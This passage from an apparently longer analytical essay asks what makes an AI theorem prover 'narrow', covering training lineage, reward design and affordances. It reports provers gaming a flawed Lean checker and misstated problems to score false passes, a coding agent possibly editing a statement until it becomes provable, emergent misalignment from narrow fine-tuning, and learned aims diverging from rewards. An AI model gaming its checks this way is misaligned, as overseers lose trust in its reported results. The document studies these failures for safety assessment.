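| Qwen3, long documents | Hundreds of billions of tokens | Mostly texts of more than 16,000 tokens |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, fine-tuning | 1.79 million examples | Formal mathematics |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, reinforcement learning | About 67,000 distinct inputs | Problems to prove and failed proofs to repair |

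The fine-tuning data have no published token total, but the model's token limit in testing gives a rough ceiling. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, allowed the model at most 40,000 tokens for a proof and its corrections. If all 1.79 million training examples were that long, they would total about 72 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the 36 trillion in Qwen3's pretraining. The true share is probably much smaller.

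The general model is also present in the prover's weights in a more literal way. After fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues averaged the new weights with those of the base model. If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and θ for the fine-tuned ones, the averaged model has weights

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. They averaged again after reinforcement learning. Their purpose was to make the model's proofs more varied, which improves the odds that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

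Even the formal-mathematics systems were trained partly on data written by general models. The first batch of proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, another specialised prover, but Qwen3 itself wrote easier and harder variants of problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 50,000 Lean statements, with its reasoning, to begin training the model that translates problems into Lean. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) trained Goedel-Prover-V2 further on about 22,400 examples, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the explanations in the initial set of repaired proofs. All of this data is about mathematics, so it satisfies the last-stage version, but it fails the generated-data version because the general models that wrote it had learned from the open internet.

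### AlphaGeometry, a clean case

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, meets all three versions if we take plane geometry as the domain. It is older than the provers discussed so far and doesn't use Lean, but its training data are unusually clean. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), Trinh and colleagues describe how they made the data.

A program drew random diagrams from simple construction steps, and a deduction engine worked out what followed from each. For every consequence, the program traced which parts of the diagram the proof had used. Sometimes the proof needed a point that the theorem doesn't mention. A textbook example is the midpoint added to the base of an isosceles triangle to prove that its base angles are equal. The language model learned to add such points, which is the inventive part of a geometry proof.

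The process produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed an added point or line. The team trained a language model on them from scratch. It is tiny by current standards, with about 150 million weights and a vocabulary of 757 tokens, compared with more than 150,000 for Qwen3. The deduction engine alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, and with the language model it solved 25.

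People shaped the data by writing the deduction rules and choosing the construction steps, but no stage of training included any human-written sentences about the world.

### The argument from data to safety

Someone who wants to conclude that a prover is harmless outside mathematics can argue as follows.

1. A model learns only what its training data contain.
2. Proof data contain little about people, networks or institutions.
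3. So a model trained on proof data lacks the knowledge to cause harm outside mathematics.

Premise 1 can't be literally true. AlphaGeometry solved olympiad problems that were not in its data, so it learned a skill that carries over to new cases. The premise is more plausible for facts that a model trained only on geometry could not work out from first principles, such as which version of a web server has a known flaw or how a particular bank verifies its customers.

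The premise also concerns all the training data, and Goedel-Prover-V2's base model learned from trillions of tokens about people, networks and institutions before it was trained on proofs. The conclusion therefore follows from the last-stage version only if we also assume that specialisation erased what the base model knew.

### How much general ability a prover keeps

The best evidence on that question concerns tool use. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Goedel-Prover-V2 on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In this benchmark, the model reads descriptions of software functions, such as a weather service or a file system, and must call the right one in the right format. Some items offer only irrelevant functions, and the correct response is to call none of them.

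They then fine-tuned the prover on as few as 100 worked examples in which a model searches Mathlib for a useful theorem and uses the result in a proof. None of the examples involved weather or file systems.

| Model | Correct calls | Correctly made no call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, the base model | 89.4% | 80.0% |
| Prover after fine-tuning on proofs | 4.6% | 95.8% |
| The same, plus 100 Lean examples | 83.8% | 21.7% |
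| Prover after reinforcement learning | 18.1% | 91.3% |
| The same, plus 100 Lean examples | 85.8% | 21.7% |

The figures for correct calls come from one of the benchmark's two problem sets. Scores on the other set showed the same pattern, falling from 81.9% for the base model to 6.1% for the fine-tuned prover, then rising to 72.9%.

An assessor who tested the prover as released would have concluded that it could barely call a function. That conclusion would have described its behaviour accurately but badly underestimated what a user could do with it. The prover kept most of its mathematical skill after fine-tuning repaired its function calling. Its score on miniF2F fell from 84.0% to 82.0% with 32 attempts per problem, and its score on a set of undergraduate problems rose from 21.5% to 25.8% because it could now look up theorems that it never produced on its own.

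Chung and colleagues conclude that specialisation had suppressed tool use without destroying it. They point out that recovery levelled off at around 100 examples, whereas a model learning from scratch should have kept improving with 1,000 or 18,000. The ability also carried over from the Lean examples to the benchmark, which uses a different format for function calls. When they blended the prover's weights with the base model's in varying proportions, the blends began mentioning tools well before they could use them.

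This is good evidence, with two reservations. First, the team repeated the 100 examples 128 times during training, so the prover saw a lot of tool use, though with little variety. A stronger test would give the same training to a model that had never learned to call functions. If that model learned just as fast, the ability would be easy to teach and its presence in the base model would matter less. Second, the prover regained the ability to use tools but not the judgement about when to use them. The last column of the table shows that it called a tool in most cases where it should have called none, probably because every training example included a search.

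Few measurements exist for most other abilities. We don't know how well Goedel-Prover-V2 writes a persuasive letter, explains chemistry or reads network code compared with Qwen3. Developers of provers have little reason to check, and when they test for forgetting, they tend to test only mathematics. *OptProver* (2026), for example, describes a prover for optimisation problems that was trained with a safeguard against forgetting. It supports the claim that the prover keeps "robust general capabilities" with two benchmarks of formal mathematics.

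One other comparison suggests that specialisation can weaken some of a model's abilities. In *Construction-Verification*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 Lean problems in applied mathematics, many of which require the model to define a solution before proving that it works. With 16 attempts at each problem, the specialists Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover each solved eight, while three general models solved between nine and twelve. Yang and colleagues think the specialists had partly lost the ability to follow instructions and often skipped the definition. They may be right, but a gap of one to four problems could easily be due to chance, and the general models were not the specialists' own base models.

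### Narrow training, broad changes in behaviour

Training a model on a narrow subject may change its behaviour on other subjects, which makes its retained knowledge matter more. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It encouraged people to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a quick way to get money, and argued for wiping out humanity. About a fifth of its answers to eight selected questions were harmful. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

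Their controls suggest that the cause was something the examples implied. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the prompts presented it as teaching material.

Later researchers produced the effect with bad medical advice, training that rewarded cheating on harmless tasks, and even innocuous data such as unusual aesthetic preferences. Their results were hard to compare because they used different models, questions and scoring rules. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to eight open models. They fine-tuned each on 13 narrow datasets and used 3,202 items to test for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out any item on the same subject as the training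 data.

If *r* is how often a model shows a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ is how often it does so afterwards, their measure is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

The denominator is how much worse the model could get. If a behaviour goes from 20% of answers to 40%, it has risen by 20 percentage points out of a possible 80, so Δ = 0.25.

Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, Δ ranged from 0.565 for the most susceptible model to 0.001 for the least. Qwen3-32B, the base of Goedel-Prover-V2, scored 0.197. Its scores on general tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following rose by only 0.6 percentage points on average. So a brief narrow fine-tuning can change how a general model behaves on unrelated subjects while leaving its abilities in place.

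Fine-tuning on one of the datasets, which consisted of misaligned answers to mathematics questions, raised deception scores by an average of 0.31 of the remaining room across the eight models, although the models gave no misaligned answers to Betley's original eight questions. Models already scored between 0.46 and 0.70 on deception before any fine-tuning, so this increase is only about 9 to 17 percentage points. A model that has become worse at answering questions can also look deceptive on this test, since the judges compare its answers with a reference. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination once and used language models as judges, so small differences between models mean little. The near-zero score of the least susceptible model, Qwen3.8-27B, may also reflect its unusual design, because the fine-tuning method could reach only some of its parts.

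This doesn't show that Lean provers are misaligned. In 12 of the 13 cases, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control on the same questions with good answers, and the controls barely changed. A prover's training set is closer to the controls' data than to insecure code, because Lean has accepted the proofs in it. The danger is greater if the model learns to trick the checker during reinforcement learning, since rewarding cheats is one of the known ways to cause the effect. An assessor using the last-stage version therefore can't infer from the subject of the final training data how far the effects of training will spread.

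The proposed explanations also suggest that the earlier training stages matter. Giordani argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on insecure code erodes the good behaviour developers had already instilled. Other research, summarised in *Follow the Gradient*, finds that different harmful fine-tunes lead to a similar internal representation of general misbehaviour, apparently because the model can reach this solution more easily than one confined to the task. In both explanations, the narrow data act on something already in the base model, either good behaviour it can lose or a broad notion of bad behaviour it can adopt, and AlphaGeometry's model has neither.

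### Knowledge that was never in the data

The whole-lineage version relies on a different claim, that a model lacks knowledge its developers kept out of every stage of training. To test a version of this claim, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025). They first removed documents related to biological weapons from some models' training data, using a list of terms and an automatic classifier. These models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop.

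The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards that developers usually add after pretraining. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance as a search result.

The contrast with the Goedel result is real but less sharp than the numbers suggest. There, a suppressed ability returned after 100 examples, while here an ability that was never present was still missing after 300 million tokens. But with 128 repetitions, Chung and colleagues' examples could have amounted to as many as 210 million tokens of training. Calling a function is also a single habit that a model can apply everywhere, while knowledge of biology consists of many separate facts, and learning one doesn't teach the model the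 others.

*Deep Ignorance* supports premise 1 of the argument about provers where that premise concerns facts. It also exposes a gap between the premises and the conclusion, because a system that lacks dangerous knowledge might still get it from a user, a file or a search tool. The filtered models could do this because they could still read English fluently and had plenty of general knowledge. AlphaGeometry's model can't, since it can't read a prompt about biology. The safety of a model with a narrow lineage therefore comes partly from lacking dangerous facts and partly from being unable to take in new ones. Removing one subject from a general model takes away the facts but leaves the ability to take them in again.

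Goedel-Prover-V2's training data provides neither kind of protection. Specialisation may have weakened the model's English or world knowledge, but nobody has shown that the loss would persist after further fine-tuning.

### Are software bugs inside the domain?

Premise 2 looks safer, because a typical page of Mathlib contains nothing about people or institutions. Formal mathematics can still cover computers, however, because a claim about what a program does can be a theorem.

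Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes the model of that name as "primarily trained for mathematics" and reports a test of it on ordinary software. A tool called Aeneas translated programs from Rust into Lean. Leanstral inferred the programmer's intent from each translation and wrote properties that the program should have. It made four attempts to prove each property and, if they failed, four to disprove it.

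Across 57 software repositories, the process flagged 47 properties that the code appeared to violate. Eleven pointed to genuine bugs, five of which nobody had reported on GitHub. One of the bugs was in a small library for encoding whole numbers. To decode a number, the program added 1 to it, which caused an overflow if the number was already the largest that fits in 64 bits. The overflow crashed the program in its testing configuration and made the released version silently return a wrong value. Mistral AI notes that ordinary testing would typically miss such a case.

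Whether this counts as mathematics depends on how the domain is defined. If it is defined by format, the whole exercise stays inside it, because Leanstral receives a Lean file and returns a Lean proof. In the translated programs that Ganguly and colleagues work with, every operation that might overflow, divide by zero or read past the end of a list carries an explicit possibility of failure, and a proof that the program works has to rule each one out. If an overflow can occur, the theorem that the program works is false. On this reading, Leanstral found the bugs by doing what it was trained to do.

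If the domain is defined by subject matter, the exercise falls outside it in two ways. Leanstral had to infer what a programmer wanted, which no axiom can settle, and its finding was about software that other people run. In practice, an assessor has more reason to care about subject matter than format, because the system found flaws in other people's code while writing only Lean. Under a format-based boundary, the system would still be classified as narrow, but that label would not rule out the ability to find such flaws.

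The test is limited evidence of danger. Three quarters of the flagged properties led to no real bug. Not every bug can be exploited, and Mistral AI does not claim that anyone could exploit the five new ones. The test also doesn't show that the skill came from training on proofs. The developers describe the training only from "mid-training" onward, a stage that normally continues from an existing model, and they don't name that model. Leanstral may have learned about overflow from ordinary code before it was trained on proofs.

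Leanstral's later training also went beyond mathematics. In one of its two reinforcement-learning environments, the model edited files and ran shell commands, as a programmer would, and was rewarded when a checker accepted the target theorems. The subject was proof throughout, but this environment also trained the model to operate a computer.

### Applying the four tests

The whole-lineage and generated-data versions best predict what a system could do outside its task. We can be confident from how AlphaGeometry's data were made that its language model can't write a fraudulent email or recall a software flaw. The last-stage version supports no such prediction, as the collapse and recovery of Goedel-Prover-V2's tool use show.

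The versions differ just as much in how easily small changes in training alter the classification. Under the last-stage version, one short round of training on Lean would reclassify the model behind a general coding agent as narrow, and another round on emails would reverse that. A developer who wanted an exemption could add a day of training on proofs at the end and change almost nothing about what the model can do. A narrow lineage is much harder to fake or to lose by accident. Someone who wanted AlphaGeometry's model to write English would have to replace its vocabulary and train it more or less from the beginning.

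Few developers will want a system whose whole lineage is narrow, because it gives up so much capability. AlphaGeometry can't handle geometric inequalities, let alone algebra, while the strongest provers of 2026 draw on general models. A rule that exempted only systems with a wholly narrow lineage would be well founded, but it would exempt hardly any of the systems that mathematicians now use.

The remaining test is whether an assessor can tell from records, before the system is used, that it is narrow. Relins and Birks list inspectable training data as an advantage of purpose-built tools, because developers can look for gaps and biases and correct them. That works when one organisation collected all the data. The developers of Goedel-Prover-V2 can document their own 1.79 million examples, but for the rest of the training data they depend on Alibaba, whose report gives totals, languages and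 broad categories but not the documents themselves. Outsiders have even less information about the data behind a prover built on Claude or Gemini.

Releasing the weights doesn't solve this. Anyone can download Leanstral 1.5, but its announcement names neither the base model nor the training data. When Mistral AI introduced the first Leanstral, it promised a technical report on its training approach. That report would help, but readers would still have to trust it. AlphaGeometry is easier to check because its data came from a procedure with a published description. A sceptic could write a similar generator, train a model on the output and see whether it behaves the same way.

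Without records, an outsider can still question the model, but only a sensible answer is conclusive. If a supposed theorem prover gives a sensible account of contract law, its lineage is general. If it produces nonsense, its lineage may be narrow, or the knowledge may be present but unused, as Goedel-Prover-V2's ability to call functions was until it was shown a hundred examples.

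## Narrow by objective

Under this definition, a system is narrow if its objective is one kind of result, even if its model has broad knowledge. A theorem prover would qualify because its only objective is to produce proofs that Lean accepts. Goedel-Prover-V2 could still count as narrow, even though its base model learned from trillions of tokens of general text. However, people use "objective" in three different senses, and a system can be narrow in one sense and general in another.

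### Three things called the objective

The training reward is the score that developers use to adjust a model's weights. The run-time task is what a user or another program tells the finished system to do. The learned aim is whatever the trained model pursues, if anything.

Suppose developers reward a model for each proof that the proof checker Lean accepts, and a user then asks it to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The developers wrote down the reward and the user typed the task, but nobody wrote down the aim the model learned. That aim might be to prove the given statement, or to get Lean to accept a proof by any means. The model might also have no aim and just produce text that resembles successful proofs.

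*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do, its "purpose", from what it optimises for, its "goal". A system has a goal in this sense only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle but no goal, because it doesn't search for anything. Training can produce a system that does search when searching helps with the task. The system's internal objective may differ from the training reward, because the programmers specified only the reward, and training kept whatever internal objective led to high reward.

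Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The reward is 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. A rule that gave 1 for reaching anything red and 0 otherwise would have produced the same score every time. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may go to a blue door or head just as skilfully for a red object. In the second case, it still navigates well but no longer pursues the aim its designers wanted.

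For a prover, "prove the statement" and "get the checking program to report a pass" are different objectives that agree as long as the checking program makes no mistakes.

### The reward as a formula

Let *s* be a formal statement and *p* a proposed proof. The simplest reward for a prover is

R(*s*, *p*) = 1 if the kernel accepts *p* as a proof of *s* from the permitted axioms, and 0 otherwise.

Real provers use variations on the plain formula. Seed-Prover 1.5 scored failures at −1, and AlphaProof's training penalized each tactic. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comes closer to the original. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, gave 1 for a proof that Lean verified and 0 for anything else. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt. The method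 compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. If eight of the 32 pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as 0.75 and each failure as −0.25.

The model's proofs often departed from the plan it had just written, so early in training even this team added a penalty for proofs that left out the planned intermediate steps.

The formula has no term for time, computation used or side effects. A proof found in a minute scores the same as one found in a month. A Lean file can run ordinary code, so if two files contain the same proof and one of them also deletes a folder, both score 1. The formula also takes *s* as given, so if the person or program that wrote *s* made a mistake, a valid proof of the mistaken statement still scores 1.

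Developers usually limit time and cost with caps outside the reward, such as DeepSeek's limits on the number and length of attempts. If the reward instead included a penalty for each hour of computing, a system might still use a thousand hours if the expected gain were large enough. A cap that holds would stop it at the limit regardless of the expected gain.

### Narrow subjects and bounded tasks

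A task is bounded if it finishes at a known point and within a fixed budget. A task with a narrow subject may still have no limit on the work or computing it requires, and a bounded task may have a broad subject.

| | Bounded | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow subject** | Prove this theorem in Lean within an hour, or report failure | Prove as many theorems about primes as you can |
| **Broad subject** | Translate this contract by noon | Make this company as profitable as possible |

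The objective "Prove the Riemann Hypothesis, however long it takes" is also unbounded. It has a clear end point but no limit on time or resources, so a system that can't find a proof would never stop working.

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time, rather than as a single agent with open-ended goals. Translation is one of his examples. A good translator needs to know a great deal about the world, but the task ends when the text is finished. On this view, an assessor should look at the limits of the task, and broad knowledge is not in itself a reason for alarm. This conflicts with definitions of narrowness based on training data.

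Bounding a task removes a reason for an AI system to keep gathering time, money or computers after the task is done, or to gather more than the task allows. But a bounded task can still be harmful. Copying a stolen database by noon, for example, is harmful even though it has a clear end point and a time limit.

### The argument from a proof-only reward

Someone who thinks a prover's reward makes it safe can argue in four steps.

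1. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the reward.
2. The reward depends only on whether the kernel accepts the proof.
3. Nothing outside the text of the proof changes whether the kernel accepts it.
4. So training gives the system no reason to affect anything except the text of the proof.

Step 3 holds for a finished proof and a perfect kernel, but the usual objection is that a system has to find the proof first, and more computing power would help it search. The actual program that checks the proof may also have flaws. Both extra computing power and a flaw in the checker could raise the reward, so on this argument a capable enough system would have reason to seek them.

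The reply concerns the length of the episode, meaning the stretch of activity over which the system collects reward. Write *q*(*b*) for the chance of finding a proof with *b* hours of computing, and let the budget be *B* hours. If a system can spend *c* hours to gain *g* more, doing so pays whenever

*q*(*B* − *c* + *g*) > *q*(*B*),

which in practice means whenever *g* is larger than *c*. If the operator ends the session after *B* hours regardless, *g* is zero, and the attempt only wastes time that the system could have spent on the proof. Extra computers that arrive after the session might help with later theorems, but that matters only to a system that gives weight to later rewards. A myopic system gives them none.

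Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter worked out this idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). Their boxed myopic agent shares a sealed room with a human operator, who scores its work. The agent is designed to maximize only its score in the current episode, which ends if the operator opens the door. Anything the agent brings about in the outside world therefore comes too late to improve that score. Cohen and his colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, including one about how much memory different models of the world need, the agent eventually comes to predict its scores with a model in which outside events don't affect them. The proof doesn't guarantee this for the early stages of learning.

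Cohen and colleagues' agent maximises the episode's reward by construction, but a trained prover has only whatever aim training left in it, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that this may not be the reward. This difference matters even though a prover looks like an easier case, with a kernel in place of the operator and a sandbox in place of the room. Anyone relying on short episodes has to assume that the learned aim doesn't reach past the episode, that the budget holds, and that episodes are separate. Separation can fail in ordinary use. Sessions in AlphaProof Nexus build on notes that earlier ones left, so the effective episode there is arguably the whole run.

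The objection that a prover could seek more computing power also rests on assumptions, and they are large ones for a model that has only ever sent tactics to Lean. The prover would have to represent the computer it runs on and plan around it. It would also need an output that could obtain the extra power, and an aim that makes this worthwhile, either because training rewarded something similar or because the model generalised in that direction. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that many trained networks don't optimise for anything, and that the conditions under which training produces one that does are very poorly understood.

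Exploiting the flawed checker requires much less of a system. It can happen to write text that passes by mistake, receive the reward, and become more likely to write similar text, all without a plan or any knowledge of its surroundings. Short episodes don't help, because the false pass raises the reward within the episode. A tight budget may make the problem worse, because when a valid proof doesn't fit the budget, a false one may be the only way to score. So the reply, given its assumptions, answers the worry about computing power but not the worry about the checker.

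### Proofs that passed without proving anything

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is the best-documented case. It has a large version with 671 billion weights and a small one with 7 billion. On PutnamBench, the small version solved 13 problems that the large one missed, raising the combined total from 49 to 62. Ren and colleagues called this unexpected and discussed it under the heading of skill discovery. They noticed that the small version often used an unusual technique that never appeared in the large version's proofs.

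Lean users soon found that at least three of DeepSeek's published proofs were invalid, two from the small model's Putnam solutions and one on miniF2F. Rute (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, on the Lean community's forum, that the fault was in Lean's front end, which processes a file before the kernel checks it. Under certain conditions, the front end failed to report that a proof had a gap. The kernel was not at fault, because the bad proofs never reached it. Rute linked the small model's unusual technique to the flaw.

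R(*s*, *p*) was 0 for these proofs, but the program that stood in for R returned 1. Developers can only train on the stand-in. The flaw was presumably present during training as well as testing, so training would have reinforced false proofs just as it reinforced real ones. In part of its procedure, DeepSeek also added each verified proof to the training data for the next round, so a false proof that passed once could have become an example for the model to imitate.

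Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often this happens. They ran the small DeepSeek model on 659 PutnamBench problems, both by sampling independent proofs and with a tree search scored partly by Lean's verdicts. They then had Lean list the axioms behind every proof that passed, which would reveal any hidden gap.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Apparent solutions | False passes | Left after the audit |
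|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Independent sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions were false. Under independent sampling, quadrupling the number of attempts produced one more real proof and four more false ones. These are single runs with small counts, and Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the difference between the rows to the search method. They suggest that a search may turn up more false passes from a model that already tends to produce them.

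The rate also varies widely between models. The same audit found no false passes from Goedel-Prover-V2's smaller version or Kimina-Prover on any of four benchmarks, and none from DeepSeek's model on three of them. An assessor therefore can't assume that a false-pass rate measured for one model, checker and set of problems holds for provers in general.

The remedies require few resources compared with training. Rute recommends listing the axioms behind each theorem, running other checks like those that volunteers later ran on the Riemann proof, and using a newer version of Lean, since its developers had already fixed the flaw. Upgrading alone may not be enough, because Vamshi and Yang used a later version than DeepSeek had, and proofs of the same kind still passed their routine check. They caught these proofs only when they looked at the axioms. Another participant in the forum discussion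 urged laboratories to use the safest available check during training, because a model that has already learned to exploit a weak one is hard to repair.

The episode supports a modest form of the objection to step 3. The model produced only text, each attempt had a fixed limit, and the subject was always mathematics, yet it learned to do something its developers didn't want. Nothing suggests that it sought computing power or affected anything beyond its own score. The episode also doesn't establish that the model had a learned aim, since a habit of writing a certain kind of text would produce the same results. It does show that a training reward doesn't fully determine what a model learns. DeepSeek put both versions through the same kind of reinforcement learning, but the technique linked to the flaw became common in one and was absent from the other.

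### Proofs of the wrong theorem

A false pass can also come from a faulty statement, which even a perfect kernel can't catch. Lean's conventions make such faults easy to introduce. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The claim that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* therefore looks true but fails for *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, where the left side is 5. Division by zero also gives zero instead of an error. Rute lists both conventions, along with missing conditions and mishandled edge cases, among the things to look for in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover. Some ProverBench problems were false as stated, and others were vacuously true because their assumptions contradicted each other.

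Rute and Zhu (2025) describe two ways this can inflate a prover's score. Some ProverBench problems came with contradictory axioms, from which a model could prove any statement. The reward formula doesn't prevent this, because those axioms are among the permitted ones. Zhu also found a misstated problem in miniF2F that the teams behind Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had overlooked. Kimina-Prover failed to solve it, while DeepSeek's model "very apparently exploited" the error.

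The highest measured rate of faulty statements comes from software. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 tasks in which a system has to write a formal specification and a program in Lean, then prove that the program is correct. They gave the tasks to three general coding agents and found that 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications were arguably wrong. The benchmark's authors reviewed the findings one by one and accepted them all. Another team's automated testing had flagged only 18 entries. Another 13 descriptions in CLEVER had more than one defensible reading, so a system could formalise one of them correctly and still fail.

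The share is probably lower than half for mathematics, because textbook theorems tend to be more explicit than program descriptions. A program description often leaves unclear what should happen with an empty list or a negative number. The forum discussions of the mathematical benchmarks contain individual cases but no overall rate.

Checking statements takes more effort than checking proofs. Rute advises asking separately whether each problem is true in English and whether it is true as translated, using AI to search for false and vacuous problems, and writing private proofs of the trickier ones.

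### The same theorem for AlphaProof and a coding agent

Suppose a mathematician states one theorem in Lean, leaving a gap for the proof, and gives AlphaProof and a general coding agent an hour each to fill it. Both systems have the same run-time task, which is to find, within the hour, a *p* for which R(*s*, *p*) = 1. The same program checks both answers.

During training, AlphaProof received reward only for proofs, while the developers of the coding agent's model must have rewarded success at many kinds of work, of which proofs may have been a small part.

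| | AlphaProof | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Accepted proofs, with a cost per tactic | Many kinds of result; details not disclosed |
| Run-time task | Prove *s* within an hour | Prove *s* within an hour |
| Learned aim | Unknown | Unknown |

Both systems are narrow if the objective is the run-time task, but only AlphaProof is narrow if it is the training reward. Slightly more is known about AlphaProof than the last row suggests. Its tree search is a planning program that people wrote, so anyone with the code can see that it looks for completed proofs. But a trained network guides the search, and what that network has learned to favor is as hard to determine as in any other trained network.

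A definition based on the run-time task would count almost any system as narrow. In *SorryDB*, Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 proof gaps from real Lean projects to general models, dedicated provers and Lean's built-in tactics. On a single try, Gemini 3 Pro filled 11.0% of the gaps, Claude Opus 4.5 filled 7.8% and Kimina-Prover filled 1.8%. The simplest tactic, `trivial`, filled 2.1%. All of them had the same task and the same check, so this definition puts Claude in the same class as `trivial`, which has no learned components.

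The difference in training can show up when the theorem is faulty. A prover trained on R can only pass or fail. It has never been rewarded for pointing out that a statement is wrong, and if the mistake makes the statement easy to prove, a proof scores 1. Sosso and colleagues also let their coding agents report a fault and argue for it. In a first run with a minimal prompt, Claude reported a fault in the reference for 66 of the 161 entries. In preliminary tests, the strongest agents had sometimes also proposed a corrected statement and proved it.

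This comparison isn't fair, because DeepSeek's prover had no option to report a fault. It still suggests that a narrow training reward has a disadvantage for safety as well as a benefit. A careful user would most want to know that the question is wrong, but reporting this falls outside the task as R defines it.

A system with broad abilities can pursue a narrow objective in unexpected ways. A coding agent that can't find a proof might fall back on habits from other work and change the statement until it becomes provable, much as a programmer might edit a failing test. Whether that succeeds depends not on the objective but on which files the agent can change and whether anything compares the final statement with the original.

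Sosso and colleagues' set-up shows how to bound the coding agent's task. Each attempt began with a fresh copy of the agent and a temporary project containing one file. It ended when the agent finished or reached the hour-long limit, and the team kept the file and a record of every tool the agent had used. This made the general agent's episodes as short and separate as a dedicated prover's. But limiting the episodes can't make the agent's training reward the same as AlphaProof's.

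### Applying the four tests

From records made before use, an assessor can establish the training reward of a dedicated prover, if its developers have published it, and the run-time task of almost any system, by reading the prompt, the time limit and the token limit. The training rewards of general models are largely trade secrets. An assessor can't establish the learned aim of any system from such records. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a fact about a model's internal workings that its behavior doesn't settle, since several aims can produce the same behavior on every case tried so far.

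The three senses of "objective" differ in how easily they change. The next prompt can replace the run-time task, so a coding agent that is narrow in this sense may be drafting emails an hour later. The training reward stays fixed until someone trains the model again. But if a flawed checker rewarded a habit, that habit remains in the weights after the checker is repaired, so the reward may no longer match the model's behavior.

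A system's run-time task, training reward and learned aim are all of little help in predicting what it could do outside its task. The run-time task gives no information about other tasks. A proof-only reward shows which behavior training strengthened, but it doesn't show that the model lacks other abilities. Goedel-Prover-V2, for example, kept its ability to call functions through a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only proofs. The learned aim would be the best guide to how a system might use an unexpected opportunity, but no one can currently measure it.

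The run-time task does worst on the last test, whether a developer can meet the definition on paper alone, because anyone can type "prove this theorem and do nothing else". A proof-only reward requires actual training, but a developer could apply it briefly to a general model and claim the label, as with a last stage of training data. The budget is harder to fake, provided that a program outside the model enforces it and keeps a log. An assessor who wants to use the objective at all would do better to ask for that log and the results of an axiom audit than for a description of what the system is meant to do.

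## Narrow by action space and affordances

A system is narrow by action space and affordances if its possible outputs, and the parts of the world they can reach, allow only a small range of effects. For example, a prover with no network connection can't send an email, regardless of the information in its model or what its training rewarded. An assessor may be able to determine what a prover could do even if they can't determine its goals.

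### Outputs and what they reach

A system's action space is the set of outputs it can produce at each step. Its affordances are the means it has of influencing the world through those outputs. The second term comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The paper defines a system's available affordances as its "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world".

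A system can have a small action space and large affordances, or the reverse. A program that can output only 0 or 1 has about the smallest action space possible, but it can flood a town if those outputs open and close the gates of a dam. A language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens can produce any of 150,000¹⁰⁰⁰ texts that are 1,000 tokens long, but none of them has any effect if the surrounding program deletes every text unread.

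The number of steps a system can take also matters. A program that outputs one binary digit at a time can spell out any English sentence, at eight digits per character, if it is allowed enough steps. An assessor who looks only at what the system can output in one step will miss this.

Sharkey and colleagues use affordances to separate three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any possible affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it can obtain. Their example of a reachable capability is that GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could do so if it can browse the web and find a calculator. Connecting a model to the internet leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged and expands the other two.

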